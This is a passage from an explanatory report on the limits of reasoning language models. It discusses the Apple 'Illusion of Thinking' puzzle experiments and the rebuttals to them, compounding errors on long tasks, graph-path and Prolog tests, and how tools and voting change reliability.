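In the economics experiment, the red herring made the reasoning models' answers slightly less consistent between runs, while the answers of models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Asking the same question twice should therefore be a little more useful with a reasoning model. Because this check only works after the model has answered, it can help a user decide whether to trust an answer but not which questions to ask.

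### Models that set their own reasoning length

An obvious way to keep extra reasoning from spoiling answers is to let the model adjust how much it does. As the first section described, many newer models vary the length of their traces and may skip reasoning altogether. This addresses the waste that Chen and colleagues measured, since a model that answers "5" immediately doesn't solve the problem twelve more times. It is less clear whether this also prevents the loss of right answers.

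Cutting reasoning short can make a model more likely to reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops a model when its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Requiring two steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions on which the model reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A model that has dropped a right answer sometimes returns to it, and the rule can stop the model before that happens.

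Training a model to choose when to reason looks more promising. The same researchers compared two models that answer questions about images: DualMind-VLM, which learned to decide whether a question needs reasoning, and VL-Rethinker, which learned to reason more. DualMind-VLM used less than half as many steps and was almost as accurate (66.3% against 66.6%). It lost right answers on 8.6% of questions instead of 11.1%, a reduction of under a quarter. The models' training also differed in other ways, so this improvement may not come from choosing when to reason.

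Guan and colleagues also found that models that wrote more after their accuracy peaked did not always lose more accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B wrote only 41% of its tokens after the peak, the lowest share of the six models tested, but lost 7.7 points. A Qwen3 model wrote 74% of its tokens after the peak and lost 5.6. Two traces for the same question also differed in their losses by about 10 points on average, so a model that chooses a length from the question alone will stop too late on some attempts and too early on others. The researchers calculated that deciding during the trace when to stop could do better, but the method they tested for doing this fell well short of what was possible.

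Telling models that they don't have to use their whole reasoning budget can help a little. When Gema and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell less on the counting questions with irrelevant code, but all the Claude models still got worse as they reasoned for longer on the questions with irrelevant numbers.

For models in use in 2026, the closest evidence is Akimitsu's economics experiment, which left every model at its default settings. The seventeen models that reason by default could choose how long to reason, but an irrelevant passage still lowered their score by 11.4 points. The experiment didn't compare the same models at a fixed reasoning length, so it doesn't show that adaptive reasoning has failed to reduce overthinking. But the passage didn't change how much the models reasoned, so better control over length would probably not have prevented most of these errors. The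 models needed to recognise that the passage was irrelevant, and they could fail to do that however long they reasoned.

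## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over them

One way to look for errors is to make a puzzle bigger, without changing its rules, until the model fails. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The reasoning models they tested solved small versions, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero, which the researchers call a collapse.

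The paper appeared in June 2025 and started an argument about whether these models reason at all. A revised version in November answered some of the critics. For someone deciding when to trust a model, it is more useful to ask whether people can predict its failures. The collapse would be easy to anticipate if models failed only on large puzzles and people could see that those were the hard ones.

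### Four puzzles that can grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player first moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest to the third peg, and then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

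| Puzzle | Task | Size | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | N disks | 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | N checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | N pairs | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
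| Blocks world | Restack lettered blocks in a given order, moving only the top ones | N blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a counterpart that answered without extended reasoning. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested a model distilled from R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use code or other tools.

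Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A simulator played out the moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary. A single illegal move made the answer count as wrong.

### Where accuracy collapsed

Shojaee and colleagues found that the results depended on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, so extended reasoning had only moved the collapse to bigger puzzles. On Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks but collapsed at nine.

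Reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, but shortened near the point of collapse, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. A short trace could therefore come from a puzzle that needs little reasoning or from one that is far too big for the model.

The simulator also recorded the first wrong move, which allows a comparison between puzzles.

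| Puzzle | Moves needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Claude was almost always right |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | The first error typically came around move 40 or 50 |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | The first error typically came around move 100 |
| Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | Claude went wrong before move 50 |
| Checker jumping, 4 of each colour | 24 | Accuracy had collapsed |
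| River crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | Claude went wrong around move 4 |

Claude could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river-crossing puzzle. The number of possible positions doesn't explain the difference. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 128 ways, about a third of them safe, whereas eight Hanoi disks can be arranged in 6,561 ways. The researchers suggest that the models had probably seen few of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training, because these are rare on the web. They add that mathematical complexity alone isn't enough to predict which puzzles a model will find hard.

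Within the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, Claude also made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The same method solves both, so a model applying it consistently would have no obvious reason to go wrong sooner on the larger puzzle.

### Output limits and a rebuttal that began as a joke

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the design of the experiments had caused the collapse. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen thought the model deserved to be listed as first author.

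Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke. According to The Decoder, Lawsen described it as full of errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later realisation that readers couldn't tell the "obvious satire" from papers submitted in earnest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, criticised AI enthusiasts in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* for treating an "error-ridden joke" as a refutation. Marcus was right about the errors, but Kellogg points out that the joke contained some real criticisms, which we can check whatever Lawsen intended.

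The first criticism was that models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen originally assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. But models generally write the full list only once. At about ten tokens a move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for twelve. It first exceeds 64,000 tokens at thirteen disks. Lawsen's original version also gave the wrong number of tokens per move for its formula.

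Lawsen corrected both mistakes and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the token limit. In the corrected paper, Lawsen argues instead that models cut long answers short when they could continue. The evidence is a model's output that describes the pattern and then stops "to avoid making this too long".

The revised Apple paper replies that the first wrong move usually comes early in the solution. If a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it listed would still be correct, so abbreviation can't explain an illegal move at step 40. The revision also drops the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks, which are roughly the ones whose solutions wouldn't have fitted within the output limit.

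Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output limits. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and output limits can't explain this because no single answer had to be long. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal.

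Another possible cause is the randomness in how models choose tokens, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off in R1 and report that the model collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes. This is true of Hanoi, where R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, but not of blocks world, where it collapsed at four blocks without randomness and thirty with it. The test also doesn't rule out small errors adding up, because a model can make mistakes even when it always picks the most probable token.

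### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen was right about a more serious problem, which is that some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across safely. The June version of the Apple paper included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have scored zero.

The revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs and explains that the puzzle's dynamics shift when a larger boat is needed. This understates the problem, since the removed puzzles were impossible to solve with the boat provided. But the researchers are right that their result stands without these puzzles, because most of their models already failed at three pairs, where an eleven-move solution exists.

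Not all reasoning models failed that early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with the small puzzles that used a boat for two, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy once you notice that two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so every position is safe. The full solution takes 197 crossings, but each round is the same. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split some pairs up and plan the crossings to avoid unsafe positions.

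The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for the model, and probably for people too. A person who had found the trick would expect 100 pairs to take longer than ten but not to require more thought. A puzzle with five pairs and a smaller boat looks easier, but its solution is much harder to find.

### Asking for a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program to print the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but the result shows that models can give a method for solving puzzles that they can't solve by listing the moves.

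Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about having to do integration by hand in an exam when software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan takes the opposite view in remarks quoted by The Decoder. Chat products often come with a code interpreter and internet access, so Chan asks why we should judge a language model without them. Taking the tools away makes sense if we want to know what the model can do unaided, but a user who has the tools should care about the error rate with them.

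Users who want to predict a model's errors need to know how it will produce its answer as well as how hard the problem is. A model may be almost certain to solve a ten-disk puzzle if it writes and runs a program, and almost certain to fail if it lists the moves itself, even though the puzzle is equally hard for a person in both cases.

### Patience or reasoning

In a related objection, Lawsen argues that the Apple researchers confused the length of a Hanoi solution with the difficulty of finding it, and that evaluations need to distinguish "reasoning from typing". Anyone who knows a simple rule can solve Hanoi with any number of disks without planning ahead. On every other turn, you move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and going back to the first peg after the last. On the turns in between, you make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

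To test whether the models failed because they couldn't find a method, Shojaee and colleagues included an algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve on Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising, since following an algorithm should take less computation than working out a solution.

The Hanoi result supports the view that the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps. The checker result is less informative, because the algorithm consists of trying possible moves and backing up when stuck, without specifying which move is right. A person given that algorithm would still have most of the puzzle left to solve, so it isn't clear that the model only had to execute prescribed steps.

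Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a more explicit rule for working out which disk to move at each step of Hanoi. They asked for the first moves of a ten-disk solution and shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised answers. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. The decline closely matched a formula based on small errors adding up, so the researchers conclude that the models' reasoning had not broken down.

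The patience objection is much weaker for the shorter puzzles. Eleven river crossings or 24 checker moves require little endurance, and the Apple researchers cite both in their defence. In one trace, Claude made errors of another kind on a river crossing with just two pairs. It repeatedly rejected safe positions because it treated an actor's own agent as absent when the agent was still on the bank. It then missed a real violation and declared its solution correct.

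Marcus sees the collapse as part of an older problem, which is that neural networks struggle to go beyond the kind of data they learned from, although he thinks they have improved somewhat since 1998. The uneven results across puzzles fit this view, as does the earlier finding that o1-preview did worse on rare versions of simple tasks. But the explanation needs an independent measure of what was in the training data. Otherwise, we could explain any result by deciding afterward which puzzles were familiar to the model.

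The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argues that the Apple paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Researchers had long reported such limits, and others had long questioned how much they mattered in practice. One way to make progress is to use problems that have short answers, always have a solution and can grow without limit.

### Finding a path through a graph

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called DeepRD. Each problem uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points with one-way links between them. The model gets the links in no helpful order and has to find a path from one point to another. For example, if the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, the path from 5 to 6 is 5→3→6.

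The researchers measured difficulty by "lookahead", which is how many rounds of searching outwards from the start it takes to find the right first step. In the example, the start has links to 4 and 3. You have to look one step beyond each to see that only 3 leads to the goal, so the lookahead is 2. A graph with hundreds of points can still have a small lookahead if the paths between them are short.

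For example, the "hard" category of an older test contains graphs with at least 26 points, but their average lookahead is below two. The reasoning models R1 and o3-mini appeared to have mastered the task, finding the path in 96% and 99% of these graphs, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for V3.

DeepRD raises the lookahead as high as 800. Accuracy fell abruptly, and for the reasoning models most of the drop came at lookaheads of around 100 to 200. The drop came at lower lookaheads when the starting point had more links. The full version of o3, tested at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when the starting point had two links and none when it had more.

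R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so the limits were not the cause. As on the Apple puzzles, the models used fewer tokens on the hardest problems. These problems didn't require them to write out thousands of moves, so answer length is a less likely explanation for the drop.

The researchers found a more ordinary kind of mistake in R1's traces. They read twenty attempts in which the model wrongly said that there was no path. In fifteen, it had missed a listed link that it had already mentioned. After that, it often continued sensibly along the wrong branch. When the model gave an incorrect path, it had usually invented a link.

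The order of the list also had a large effect. Even when all the points formed a single chain and the model only had to keep finding the next link, accuracy fell on long chains. When the researchers listed the links in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. A person would also find the ordered list much easier, because the next link would always be on the next line.

Models did worse when the same graphs were put into words. The researchers turned each link into a statement such as "everyone who is A is B" and asked only for the next step in a proof. Accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between about 10 and 64. It levelled off near one half when there were two possible next steps and near one quarter when there were four, as guessing would produce. A model with a 50% success rate on the two-option problems could therefore do almost none of them without guessing, though a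 user who saw that rate might think it could do half.

Most real problems may be small enough for the models to handle. In two large collections of real-world graphs, 99% of the possible questions had a lookahead of about 100 or less. But the researchers also examined a collection of mathematical proofs, using the number of lines as a rough equivalent of lookahead. Half the proofs had more than 16 lines, and a quarter had more than 32. If the comparison is fair, a substantial minority of the proofs are in the range where models failed.

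Users would have trouble seeing where that range begins. A list of several hundred links looks daunting whether the lookahead is 2 or 200, and the only way to find out the lookahead is to start solving the problem. People would probably recognise all of these problems as tedious, but they couldn't tell the ones a model nearly always solves from the ones it nearly always fails.

### Newer models and smaller steps

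The pattern was still present in models from late 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell sharply, often by more than half, at a size that depended on the task. Doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

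The researchers expect real step-by-step reasoning to get worse gradually, so they take the abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But accuracy could also fall abruptly for a solver that follows the right method and makes occasional mistakes. By the researchers' own formula, each extra disk in Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver that got 99% of moves right would complete 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones.

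Models do much better if they don't have to produce the whole solution at once. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy for checker jumping and had them work in short stretches from the current position. When several attempts at the next move disagreed, the system had the model look eight moves ahead and took a vote. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with seventeen checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The Apple paper's models had collapsed at 24 moves, though they were older and did not have this strategy.

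Before adding the lookahead, Pushkin and Abbé had the models make each move in isolation, which showed where the models went wrong. On Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. On checker jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few moves in the larger puzzles went wrong more than half the time. Voting didn't help on those moves, because the model kept making the same mistake. In the terms of the previous section, these errors were mostly bias rather than variance.

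The difficult moves also mostly differed from one model to the next, which makes them very hard for a person to anticipate. Although the strategy was the same throughout, GPT-5.2 might have no trouble with a move that o4-mini got wrong.

These results show that a threshold can quickly go out of date. The newest models tested are from late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. A limit of eight disks or 24 checker moves applies only to the models and conditions tested, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a current model with a code interpreter.

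### Would a person have foreseen the collapse?

Shojaee and colleagues didn't give their puzzles to people. Their reply to critics covers output limits, randomness, impossible puzzles, tools and supplied algorithms, but not this omission. Without human results, we can't say whether the models failed where people do.

Without a human baseline, it was easy to assume that people would do well. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite a *Guardian* article by Marcus whose headline describes "puzzles a child can do". A child can learn to solve Hanoi with three or four disks. At two seconds a move, a person who knows the rule needs eight and a half minutes to solve it with eight disks and more than two hours with twelve. A person would also normally see the pegs, whereas the models had to keep track of the disks in text. Many people would surely make a mistake if they had to write out the 255 moves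 for eight disks that way.

Marcus's side could answer that a computer should be better than a person at following a rule hundreds of times, which is a reasonable criticism of the models. But if people would make mistakes on the same long puzzles, the collapse isn't evidence that the models fail in different places than people do.

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes it harder for people in one sense, because, as with long multiplication, a bigger problem takes longer and offers more chances to slip. The models' accuracy fell as disks were added, as a person would expect. The collapse was sharp enough to come close to the strict concordance that the *Nature* paper describes.

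But people would have had little reason to expect the collapse at eight disks rather than five or twelve. If they judged the puzzles by length, they also wouldn't expect a model that can make a hundred correct Hanoi moves to fail after four moves in a river-crossing puzzle. They might predict better by considering how much planning each puzzle needs. River crossings have been popular brainteasers for centuries, presumably because people find them tricky even though the solutions are short. If so, Claude's failure at three pairs looks less strange, and human judgement may have been a better guide than the number of moves. Testing this would require a study that gave people and models the same puzzles.

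Someone who can judge which puzzles are harder still wouldn't know where a model's accuracy collapses. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve small river crossings that other models from the same year failed, and the puzzle size at which any model's accuracy collapsed could change with the wording of the request or the use of a tool. A user could find that size by trying increasingly large puzzles, but would have to repeat this for each new kind of puzzle and each new model.

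## Long mechanical tasks and conceptually hard ones

The models in Apple's experiments kept failing on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when the prompt contained the method. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by separating planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, so only execution could go wrong.

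### Keeping a running total

The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word and has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two words are 88 and 57.

Without extended reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within fifteen turns, even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

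In another experiment, the researchers put many words into a single turn. They looked for the largest number of words at which each model gave the right total at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| Large models answering directly, without written reasoning | 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

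These figures date from 2025 and are approximate, because the researchers gave each of the leading models only 20 to 50 problems. Still, the gap between the first row and the rest is very large, probably because a reasoning trace lets the model write down intermediate totals. Multiplication also depends heavily on written working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without written working most models can do more than 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones.

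### How small error rates compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p × p and three with probability p × p × p, so for n steps:

chance of an error-free run = p<sup>n</sup>

To find the longest run that the model completes with some probability s, set p<sup>n</sup> = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, and therefore:

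n = ln s ÷ ln p

The table gives the results of these formulas for three levels of accuracy. The runs of 255 and 1,023 steps are as long as the shortest Hanoi solutions for eight and ten disks.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 255 steps | Success over 1,023 steps | Longest run at 50% success | Longest run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | 68 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | 692 | 10 |
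| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable run ten times as long. This is the "illusion" in the paper's title. By the same formula, GPT-5's run of 2,176 steps corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's run of 120 steps to about one in 540. Either model would probably make no mistakes on a test of 100 single steps.

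The last column shows how small a low-error region can be. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing nearly 700 steps, but a user who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred attempts can trust it with only about ten steps.

### Errors that breed errors, and errors that models repair

In the running-total task, p wasn't constant. Without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake carried forward doesn't by itself explain the fall.

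To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, the largest models without extended reasoning were almost perfect. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Since language models learn to produce probable text, a list of wrong totals may lead them to write another wrong one.

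Qwen3's reasoning models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked on each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning traces in the conversation.

A single mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model number 400 records in order, with reasoning turned off. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to one of its counts, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

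On other tasks, models do recover from errors. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long web tasks, where a wrong click is often easy to reverse. The model completed 44.5% of them within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, so it finished more than half of the remaining tasks in the second 100 steps. The compounding formula would underestimate the success rate on such tasks if every wrong click counted as fatal.

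The formula can also be wrong about the shape of the decline. Raju and Netrapalli found that it was a poor fit for their data on arithmetic and similar tasks. In their alternative, small disturbances build up as the text gets longer, and the model makes a mistake only when the total crosses a threshold. A simple case of their formula gives the accuracy on a task of length c as 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>, where r is the level of noise. The table compares the two formulas when both give 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

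| Steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Threshold | 99.998% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

With a threshold, there is a real low-error region for short tasks, and accuracy then falls more steeply. The researchers' formula matched most of their results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model switched methods depending on the length of the numbers, because the formula worked once they made the model use a single method.

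### A short problem that needs one idea

A proof can take only a few easy steps and still be one that many people would never find. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the 62 squares that are left. There are far too many arrangements to prove this by trying them out. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

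Suppose a solver has a 20% chance of having the right idea for a new problem like this, and then needs five steps, each with 99.9% accuracy. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 20%. A running total of 1,023 numbers needs no new idea, and the same solver gets it right 36% of the time. If accuracy per step rises to 99.99%, success on the running total rises to 90%, while success on the short problem stays at about 20%. A better chance of having the right idea would improve success on the short problem but not on the running total. So a model can improve greatly on one kind of problem without improving on the other.

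People probably call the running total easy because they judge it by a single step, which only requires adding two numbers. The risk of error at each step only becomes noticeable over a thousand steps. The chessboard problem seems hard because people get stuck on it immediately.

But long tasks are also hard for people in practice. Sinha and colleagues say that humans, unlike the models they tested, typically get better at a task as they repeat it, but they didn't test any people. Practice helps at first, but fatigue and boredom later make people careless. At five seconds each, 2,176 additions would take about three hours. Someone who made one mistake in every 500 additions on average would have a 1% chance of reaching the right total, compared with GPT-5's 80%. As with long multiplication, a person patient enough to check the work would catch most mistakes.

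The ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, allow a more direct comparison of size and conceptual difficulty. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, a blog post by anokas from the time of o3's announcement, compared success rates on puzzles of different sizes. Models did worse on larger grids, while people's success hardly depended on size. o3 did better than the average person on small puzzles but worse on the largest.

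anokas then enlarged some puzzles by duplicating every row and column, which leaves the rule the same but quadruples the number of squares. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try, it solved only 8 in the larger version. Chance could explain some of this drop, since o1-mini had solved just 39 of 57 puzzles when anokas retested ones it was already known to solve. But that is 68%, compared with 21% for the enlarged puzzles. The models received the grids as rows of digits, whereas people see a picture and may barely notice the extra squares.

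### Longer tests in 2026

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on written arithmetic procedures, such as "add the first two numbers, then divide the result by the second". The models included small ones and large open ones, most of them trained for reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with five steps to 20% on those with 95. Models almost never followed a wrong answer with a right one in the same response. Not every step was easy, though, because some procedures consisted entirely of multiplication, which can produce enormous numbers.

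The compounding formula is easy to misuse on averages like these. A success rate of 63% over five steps implies 91% accuracy per step, which would leave almost no chance of completing 95 steps. The actual figure was 20% because the average combines very different models and procedures. Some models failed even on short procedures, and others still succeeded on many of the long ones.

Stronger models also struggled with long chains of logic. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) gave eight reasoning models rules and facts in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and asked whether a statement followed from them. Each kind of conclusion had only one rule, so the models never had to choose between routes. They had to trace the statement back through the rules and check that the facts supported it.

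The models were nearly perfect when the chain was short, but most were close to chance once it was more than ten rules deep. GPT-5.5, the best of them, fell to 67% at a depth of 20, on questions where guessing gives 50%. The problems involve more work than their depth suggests, because each rule can branch into several others, and the deepest problems ran to about 62,000 tokens. The researchers capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, which may have lowered some scores.

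As the problems grew, many models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements, but it identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. Many of its correct answers therefore didn't come from tracing the chain successfully.

The researchers then tested the effects of text length and chain depth separately. Four open models got 99% right when the answer was a fact stated in a very short text. When the text was about 2,600 tokens long, they got 86% right on such questions and 68% on questions ten rules deep. A long document can therefore cause errors even when the question requires a single lookup.

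### What code and other tools change

An ordinary Prolog program solved the largest of these problems in half a second. Code would make the running total easy too, but the model would still have to get the numbers into the program correctly. That is easy if the program reads them from a file, but riskier if the model copies them out.

Tools help less if the model has to carry information from one call to the next. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The tools did all the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in order and pass four numbers from one round to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no code, though the researchers had aborted some of them during development.

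The tools never returned a wrong result. The model failed by passing on the wrong number, repeating or skipping calls, or stopping early. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, which would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. Success also collapsed when a software setting that most users would never see removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

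Voting can make even a fairly unreliable model accurate over a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, for one move at a time, giving it the strategy and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking the model for the same move until one option was three votes ahead of any other.

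If each answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers all agree on the same move, a lead of k votes selects the right move with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion. The whole solution would then succeed 99.9% of the time, whereas without voting it would almost never succeed. But voting only works if mistakes differ between attempts, and Pushkin and Abbé found that they don't on the hard moves of checker jumping. Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand.

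Tools and memory don't guarantee a right answer even on fairly short calculations. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), a system that used both to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations got 83.4% right, compared with 72.9% when the model answered in one response. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that completing long tasks depends increasingly on the software around a model, which catches and repairs its errors. Two products built on the same model could therefore fail at very different task lengths.

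### Can a user see the length beforehand?

Users can often see that a task is long by counting the rows in a spreadsheet or the digits in a multiplication. For the same kind of task done in the same way, more steps usually mean more risk of error. But a user who checks only the answers to questions that seem hard wouldn't check the sum of a thousand rows, because adding them up doesn't seem hard. It would be better to decide what to check by asking how many steps the task would take by hand and whether a single mistake would spoil the result.

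As with the Apple puzzles, this still wouldn't show where the risk becomes serious. On the running-total task, GPT-5 could handle eighteen times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users also may not know in advance whether a model will use code for a given request.

A task's length can also be hidden. "Does this expense claim comply with the policy?" is a short question, but answering it may require following a long chain of rules. The user can see how many pages the policy has, but would have to trace the rules to find out how many the answer depends on. Users also can't rely on length to spot difficult problems like the chessboard, which take only a few lines to state and a few to solve.

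When a program can do the work, users can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the model to write and run one. They can then check a short piece of code instead of a thousand steps.

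## Questions that people find trivial

Some of the questions that models get wrong are short, need no insight or special knowledge, and look so easy that few users would think to check the answer. The *Nature* study found such errors in models that answered without extended reasoning, so we need to know whether reasoning models still make them.

Reasoning models also fail questions that people find trivial, though much less often. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test made up entirely of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that none of 18 models could answer all of them reliably.

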